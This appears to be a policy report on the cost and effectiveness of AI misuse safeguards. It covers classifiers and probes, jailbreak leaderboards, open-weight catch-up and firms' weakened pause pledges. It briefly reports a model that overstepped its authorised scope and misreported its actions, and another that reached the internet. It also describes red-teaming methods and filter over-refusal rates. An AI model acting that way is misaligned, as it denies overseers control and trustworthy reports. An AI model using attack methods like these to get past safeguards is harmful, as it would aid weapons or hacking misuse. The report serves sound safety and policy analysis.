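A more capable model can cause harms that its predecessor could not, and old filters may not cover them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each trained or instructed to detect particular kinds of harm. Before releasing one new tool, the company also had to develop new ways to detect misuse and to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Some capabilities are discovered only after release. In its share prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it may then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

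Test results also go out of date, because an attack that fails on one model may work on the next. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that American and British government testers examined several versions of the company's classifiers before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Models also do longer jobs than they used to. An agent may read files, run programs and open web pages hundreds of times in one task, and each step gives an attacker another opening and the filter another chance to interrupt legitimate work. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 1% of 20-step tasks but 22% of 500-step tasks. To get the longer tasks back to 1%, the developer would have to cut the filter's false-alarm rate by a factor of 25. A filter that was good enough for a chatbot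 may therefore need more work simply because customers start using the model as an agent.

Developers would have to repeat some of their work on safeguards even if nobody built a stronger model, because attackers keep learning. When Anthropic's researchers revisited their 2025 classifier design, testers made another 695,000 attempts to beat it. They found 13 attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

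Such attacks can damage the model's performance. One attack cut its score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The wide gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

Much of the work on safeguards carries over to a stronger model, including written rules, labelled examples, records of past attacks and methods of building filters. Anthropic's next design began with its existing classifier for requests, which worked well on whole exchanges without special training.

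### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described that design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the request and another read the answer, so both could miss a danger that is obvious only when the two are read together. The new "exchange classifier" checks the request, then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes. Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, and the only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. But the system needed 50% more computing than the old one because a larger classifier checked the answers.

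Most traffic is harmless, so the researchers next put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute and screens everything, but it cannot refuse a request. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger classifier for a decision. It can therefore be oversensitive without annoying anyone, since a false alarm only uses a little more compute. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier on its own. Newer models and better engineering had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third, so the two-step arrangement cut the remainder by slightly less than half.

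The lightweight classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, because it ran on every exchange. The researchers replaced it with a probe, which adds little computation because it uses numbers the main model already produces for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

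Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, which makes it hard to train a probe to classify unfinished answers. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. In training, they also gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could score a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later became dangerous.

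Probes are also useful for defence in depth, because a probe and a classifier are less likely to miss the same attacks than two classifiers are. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Together, the probe and a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. The combined score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier. These are Anthropic's own results for each stage:

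| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. The 2025 paper reported that its filters added 23.7% to computing. If the exchange classifier added about as much, the final system adds less than 1%. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have blocked.

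The evidence that protection also improved is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system. If it were as easy to beat as the previous version, they would still have found one or none about half the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series of tests. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and much effort. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic greatly reduced the cost without an obvious loss of protection.

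A better filter does not guarantee fewer blocked requests either. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a session with 20 requests would trigger the filter about 1% of the time. Fable 5, released five months after the paper, switched to another model in up to 5% of sessions. The figures aren't directly comparable, because we don't know how long Fable 5's sessions were and its filters also covered hacking. But Anthropic chose a much wider safety margin for the more dangerous model, giving up some of the convenience that better filters had made possible. For such a model, lost sales could easily cost more than the computing needed to run the filters.

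### Predicting the cost of the next probe

A probe depends on the internal numbers of one particular model, so it can't be reused as it is on the next. Wu and Wei (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that each new model or area of harm needs a retrained probe and new labelled examples, and that nobody knows in advance how many examples are needed. They tried to find a formula to predict this number.

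The researchers built six sets of up to a million examples each, covering tasks such as spotting harmful requests, jailbreaks and false statements. The examples came in pairs that were identical except for the part that decided the label, so a probe could not succeed just by noticing suspicious words. They then trained probes on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million labels.

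They measured error as the chance that a probe gives a harmless example a higher danger score than a harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, they found:

error = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N), where F = A / N^α

F is the lowest error a probe can reach on that model, however many labels it gets. B determines how quickly more labels bring the error down to F. For one family of models tested on telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15, α was 0.22 and B was 3,400.

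With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model would need only about 1,700 labels to reach 14%. Presumably larger models represent the difference between true and false more clearly, so a probe needs fewer labels to find it. This is the best evidence that one recurring task, labeling data, takes less work as models grow.

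Formulas fitted on smaller models predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, and to within 0.05 in 97%. A safety team could use these predictions to decide how many labels to buy before it trains a probe. It would still have to fit the formula separately for each task and model family, because the constants vary a lot. Doubling model size cut the lowest error by 24% in one family but only 7% in another.

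Wu and Wei also measured performance on fixed test examples, including known jailbreaks. Attackers look for the examples a probe gets wrong, and Wu and Wei's formula does not predict how hard those are to find. Developers can use the formula to spend less on labels and experiments, but they still need red-teaming.

### Reusing protection within a model

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) puts protection into a small add-on that a developer can attach to a finished model. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's published statement of how its Claude models should behave. Some were conversations in which an AI gives advice on difficult situations, and others were stories about an AI that follows the statement's principles. Claude Opus 5 also wrote a similar number of documents based on a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values.

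The researchers trained one add-on on each set, then subtracted the one trained on the handbook set from the other. This removed changes that came only from the style of the documents. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the resulting add-on was about one ten-thousandth of the model's size.

Neither add-on was trained on harmful requests, yet the model resisted about 30 percentage points more of the attacks spread over several messages. Without the subtraction, the gain was about 15 points. The researchers had trained the add-on on an early version of the model and attached it to the finished chat version without retraining, so a developer using this method might not have to repeat the work each time it trains the same model further.

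The savings might not carry over to the next generation of models, because the researchers never tested moving an add-on between generations. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they expect the add-on to help less if a developer has already trained the model on similar principles. In tests, the add-on also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous by 10 to 18 percentage points, and it made the models worse at coding.

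Those refusals would be too great a drawback if they applied to everyone. But the developer can adjust the add-on's strength while the model is in use, turning it up for accounts flagged by monitoring and leaving it low or off for the rest. That would give the developer an option between answering normally and ending the conversation.

### Why the total can still rise

There is much less evidence about the total effort safeguards take than about the computing they use, but Anthropic still needed people to work on them after its filters improved. It says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It also announced a team to watch for reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock, and promised dedicated staff and computing for joint work with the US government.

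But Anthropic gave no headcount or budget, so the doubling could mean ten more people or several hundred. Transfers just before a launch may also be temporary. And the company published the statement as it brought Fable 5 back after the suspension, when it had good reason to stress how seriously it took the problem.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with no product to defend, says the strongest safeguards it tested came from "more than a year of steady investment". It adds that other developers can now follow the same path, because the methods are public and already in commercial use. Some of that investment therefore seems to have been needed only because those developers went first. A company that follows can skip many failed experiments, but it still has to build, test and maintain its own system.

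OpenAI reports that it used 700,000 hours of computing to search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. At an assumed $3 an hour, the search would have cost about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of its size. Hours of computing can't be compared with a doubling of staff, so the two companies' figures don't show which spends more on safeguards.

A hypothetical company shows how the total can rise while every unit cost falls or stays the same. Over a year, its traffic grows fivefold and its models become dangerous in three more fields:

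| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Filter computing per 1,000 requests | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| **Total for filter computing** | $10 million | $5 million |
| Fields of harm covered | 2 | 5 |
| Rules, data and red-teaming per field | $5 million | $4 million |
| **Total for rules, data and red-teaming** | $10 million | $20 million |
| Requests that a person reviews | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
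| Cost of each review | $50 | $50 |
| **Total for reviews** | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| **Total for protection** | $25 million | $37.5 million |
| Total per 1,000 requests | $2.50 | $0.75 |

The company spends 50% more on protection but 70% less per request. Computing is the only part whose total cost falls, because its unit cost drops faster than traffic grows. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. If filtered traffic also grew 3.8-fold while the filters became 29 times cheaper to run, as the January paper suggests, their total cost would have fallen by about 87%. The $8.95 billion also covers training and running the models,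 so it does not show what Anthropic spent on safeguards.

Safeguards can become easier to afford even as total spending on them rises. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold over the same period, to $16.3 billion, so its spending on safeguards could have grown tenfold and still taken a smaller share of revenue.

Safeguards cost smaller developers more per request, because the cost of rules, data and red-teaming hardly depends on how many customers they have. If the hypothetical company had a tenth of its second-year traffic, it would still pay $20 million for that work. Protection would then cost $4.35 per 1,000 requests, nearly six times as much as with its full traffic. Shared training data, shared attack records and published methods could reduce the difference, but a small developer that pays only for what its customers notice will be tempted to leave some fields uncovered.

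## Does one weakly guarded model undo the others' safeguards?

If a small developer's safeguards leave some fields uncovered, attackers refused by other companies' models can use that developer's model instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states this concern in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, expects that attackers will always have a less guarded model to use. "One set of responsible players will put in guardrails, another set won't," he says in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, though he still thinks safeguards are worth the effort.

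If one weakly guarded model undoes the others' safeguards, a company that protects its own model well achieves little. Whether it does depends on how much safeguards differ between companies, and on whether the weakly guarded models are good enough for what attackers want to do.

### The same attacks on four models

Safeguards differ a lot. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

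They tried each attack on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they began with eight requests per field. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of those moved on to 24 new requests, and attacks that again succeeded on at least half moved on to the field's full set of 72. An attack that worked on more than three quarters of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

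| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap is clearest in the expert's attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one field, but none were on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attacks on those two models would be universal in any field. The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. They are useful for comparing models but are not market prices.

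Grok 4.5's developer seems to have fixed its safeguards for biology but not for the other four fields. The expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, and finding a universal jailbreak for hacking cost only $24. The technical report therefore doesn't support the launch post's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every field, because the report counts any attack that was universal in at least one field.

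FAR.AI also used the attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences that stop attacks of the tested kinds, if they are known or easy to find, from reliably getting practical help with these weapons or with hacking. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard. FAR.AI recommends defences like those competitors already use, including separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that follow the model's reasoning and internal calculations.

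### What the comparison leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies. These take more resources to run but can work particularly well on the best-defended models. AISI found universal jailbreaks that get GPT-5.6 to help with hacking, so Sol's clean result shows only that it resisted a fixed set of attacks that take fairly few resources.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. An AI judge decided which replies gave real help, and it missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack that worked on 90% of a field's requests would score about 69%, which is below the bar.

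A larger gap is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would help an attacker more than existing tools do. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that severity varies, and the test did not measure it. But his reply doesn't explain why the same attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on two competing models.

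FAR.AI has ties to the industry, since it also does red-teaming for leading AI companies. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, has also taken a side in the policy debate, calling the idea that AI companies can regulate themselves "nonsense". FAR.AI gave the companies the full findings before publication so that they could correct errors, and it offers governments and established security researchers an unredacted version so that they can check the ranking.

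All four developers have released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup launched in December 2026, includes tests of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Each score is the chance that a single attempt at misuse succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological misuse, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts on Neon and after about 50 on Astra.

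One successful attack gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does, so we can't tell from these scores whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found. The scores do suggest that persistence helps attackers, and iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards in both fields weakening under sustained pressure.

### The cheapest model that can do the job

An attacker doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough. Let cᵢ be how capable model i is once someone has jailbroken it, and pᵢ the cost of the jailbreak. For a task that needs capability c, the attacker pays:

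price(c) = the lowest pᵢ among models with cᵢ ≥ c

Four invented models show what follows from this. For simplicity, the open-weight model costs nothing to jailbreak.

| Model | Capability once jailbroken | Cost of a jailbreak | Tasks for which it is the cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $20,000 | Above 80, up to 90 |
| B | 80 | $15,000 | Above 60, up to 80 |
| C | 60 | $300 | Above 40, up to 60 |
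| D (open-weight) | 40 | $0 | Up to 40 |

A weakly guarded model undoes the others' safeguards, but only for tasks it is capable of. For a task that needs a capability of 50, the attacker can use model C and pay $300, however well the other two companies protect A and B. For a task that needs 70, C is not capable enough, and the attacker has to pay $15,000.

The effect of changing safeguards also depends heavily on which company changes them. If C's developer raised the cost of a jailbreak to $15,000, tasks between 40 and 60 would become 50 times as expensive for attackers, even if nobody else did anything. If B's developer doubled its cost to $30,000, attackers would switch to A and pay $20,000, so only a third of the increase would have any effect. Weak safeguards are most dangerous on the most capable model, because if A's developer dropped its safeguards altogether, every task up to 90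 would be free.

FAR.AI's ranking measures the cost of jailbreaking each model, but not what the model can do once jailbroken. The tests scored written answers to single requests, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools or long tasks. The results therefore don't show whether a jailbroken Grok 4.5 could do the hacking that Fable 5's classifiers block. If it could, Anthropic's extra caution about hacking mostly inconvenienced honest users, but if it couldn't, Anthropic's safeguards were useful however poorly Grok was protected.

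The formula also assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and can easily switch to it. Many don't, and some will give up after a refusal or attract attention while they look for an alternative. But switching is easy for anyone determined. Timm and colleagues, for example, switched to open-weight models to help rate the harmful requests in their test because closed models often refused.

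The industry has started to build this reasoning into its ratings. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum for scoring jailbreaks that help with hacking. Reviewers give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The score for added capability limits the overall rating, and it is zero if existing models or tools can already do as much. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

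Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a flawed measure of whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally poor safeguards. Each can give its own jailbreaks zero for added capability, because attackers could get the same help from the other company's model. Neither model would seem to need urgent repair, even though attackers would lose a great deal of help if the companies repaired both. The Forum says that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary procedures. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids this problem because it requires the same defences of every developer, whatever its competitors allow.

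### How much time a safeguard buys

Once an open-weight model can do a task, people can get help with it for little more than the cost of computing, and closed models' safeguards no longer make much difference. Open-weight developers do train their models to refuse, but this training is easy to defeat. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with success rates of 98–100% in every field tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Davies estimates that open-weight models are generally about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

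A safeguard on a leading closed model therefore protects a capability only until open-weight models acquire it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind leading closed models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so if the gap has stayed the same, open-weight models should match it between October 2026 and February 2027. The gap is an average across general tests, though, and open-weight models could acquire a particular dangerous skill earlier or later. Distillation can shorten the gap, and a weakly guarded closed model can make the safeguard useless before open-weight models catch up.

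A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. If open-weight models catch up after four months, defenders will have repaired about 600 flaws, leaving about 400 for attackers to find. If they catch up after eight months, about 160 will be left. The four-month delay therefore provides much of the benefit of the eight-month one.

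The example also shows why security professionals' complaints matter. If guardrails slowed defenders so that they needed six months to repair half the flaws, about 630 would remain after four months and 400 after eight. The guardrails would have to hold attackers back for twice as long to achieve the same result. Delay helps most when defenders get the new model early and attackers get it late, which is the purpose of restricted-access programmes.

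In biology, a delay of a few months leaves less time to strengthen defenses. Companies that make DNA can update their screening software, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take longer than that. So the main benefit of the delay is that fewer people can get the help in the meantime. That may matter a lot if the help would make a catastrophe much more likely, but each capability will still reach open-weight models eventually unless their developers keep the dangerous knowledge out of them.

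### What guardrails have prevented

People have tried to misuse models, and some have succeeded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the first break-ins, but the company detected the campaign through its monitoring and banned the accounts. Criminals have also sold AI-generated ransomware, as Meserole told Congress.

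Members of Boko Haram, an armed group in north-east Nigeria, have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violent attacks, according to a University of Cambridge report by Antonia Juelich that Timm and colleagues cite. These models come from different companies, and some are much better protected than others. What the models gave attackers also matters. The soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the blast, but OpenAI said the information he got from it was already public.

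These cases show that misuse happens and that safeguards sometimes fail. They can't show which models attackers use most, because the companies that look hardest for misuse find the most of it. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers used a model running on its computers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had a record of it. Public reports may therefore make a carefully monitored model look more dangerous than an unmonitored one.

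Harm that a safeguard prevented is harder still to find. A developer can count its refusals, but a refused user may have been a student, or an attacker who got the answer elsewhere an hour later. The expected benefit of blocking one real attacker is:

(1 − s) · (q₁ − q₀) · H

Here s is the chance that the attacker gets equally good help elsewhere, q₁ the chance that the attack succeeds with that help, q₀ the chance that it succeeds without it, and H the harm it would cause. Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion of damage and a model's help raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Each refusal then prevents an average of $5 million in damage if half of the refused attackers get equally good help elsewhere, but only $100,000 if 99 in 100 do.

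Evidence about the weakest link helps to estimate s. The best evidence on q₁ − q₀ in biology comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025 and published in 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

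Supporters of lighter safeguards can fairly cite this result, because if models barely help novices in a real laboratory, blocking novices' questions prevents little harm. The trial also suggests that models' very high scores on written tests overstate how much the models help someone who has never handled cells or pipettes.

But the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous amount of help. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished the sequence. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate by as much as six percentage points, which would nearly double it. In the example above, an increase of one point was enough to make each block worth millions of dollars. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked, and about models released since mid-2025.

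More trials with stronger models would improve the estimate of q₁ − q₀. Companies could learn more about s by checking whether people banned by one company become customers of another. These checks would raise privacy problems and would miss anyone who had switched to an open-weight model on a private computer.

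## Do firms keep safeguards and promises that cost them?

Safeguards cost developers money, while the harm they prevent is mostly invisible. If companies drop safeguards that become expensive, voluntary promises are a poor substitute for rules. Since 2023, companies have kept some safeguards that cost them sales, but four of the largest have weakened the promise that could have cost them the most, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

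### The promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately answered the questions for every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

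The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Every company published what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

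Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company gets zero for guarding its parameters well without saying so and full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignores. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. The study therefore shows that the public cannot confirm about half of what the companies promised, but not that the companies broke those promises.

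### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards fell short. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version without that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. The second was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the third was that one company might not be able to achieve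 the strictest safeguards alone. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

Anthropic's old pledge had an escape clause, though people often describe it as unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the clause to a footnote. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

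Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors do. It also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. Outside experts have to review the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

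Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see more good in it. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. They also prefer honesty about competition to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would alarm anyone as much as a pause would. The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, and adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*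 (2026).

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep selling would have found them just as plausible. Anthropic kept safeguards it had already built, at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped a promise that could have required it to pause while competitors advanced. If a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it is about to become difficult, the public can treat that promise only as a statement of the company's current intentions.

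### The same retreat elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest edition of a twice-yearly ranking by an American nonprofit, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. Some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026:

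| Company | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The overall grades are a rough guide to misuse safeguards, because they also cover matters such as military contracts, watermarks and the treatment of whistleblowers. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. Mistral, which publishes its models' parameters, told AFP that the ranking does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The finding about pause pledges is firmer than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary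 system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

### Models that companies held back

Some of the same companies have nonetheless given up sales for safety. The clearest case is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos Preview. The US government did not intervene until June, so nobody appears to have forced the company. The policy it had adopted in February probably did not require the restriction either, since Williams and Freund note that it no longer mentioned hacking.

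Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, until it launched Fable 5 with heavy safeguards. Holding the model back also benefited the company, because reports that a model is too dangerous to sell make its developer look far ahead of competitors, and a wave of break-ins traced to Mythos would have badly hurt its business. These motives don't make the restraint less useful, but they make it harder to predict what Anthropic would do without them.

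OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra followed from a written policy. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or run a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. At that level, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its protections and limited Astra's full hacking abilities to approved users.

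The restrictions hardly affected the rest of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach ordinary paying subscribers within days. In October OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that also reaches the Critical level, to the same broad public, using the protections built for Astra.

GPT-6.2, released in November, is better evidence that OpenAI will accept safeguards that make its products less useful. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in the company's own test on known browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response. It concedes that this obstructs some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6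 Astra even for security work it permits, which is unusual for an upgrade. However, the new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so some of the extra strictness may compensate for that weakness.

In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Customers dislike both faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale less than two months later. The company also stopped training its most capable models that month after one of them got onto the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.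 Both decisions show that OpenAI will delay work on a model that misbehaves, but they are little evidence of whether it would give up sales to stop customers from misusing one that works well.

Restraint can also look more voluntary than it is. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. OpenAI did this because the US government had asked for time to assess the model, according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

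### Who will listen to a jailbreak report

Companies' treatment of people who report jailbreaks is a useful test of their promises. A reporting channel costs little next to a delayed launch, and it helps a developer find weaknesses before criminals do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published in August, found that most leading developers still did not offer a proper one:

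| Developer | How an outsider could report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic (hacking with Fable 5) | Open to anyone, unpaid | No agreement, but publication timed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement |
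| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No promise of action |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None |

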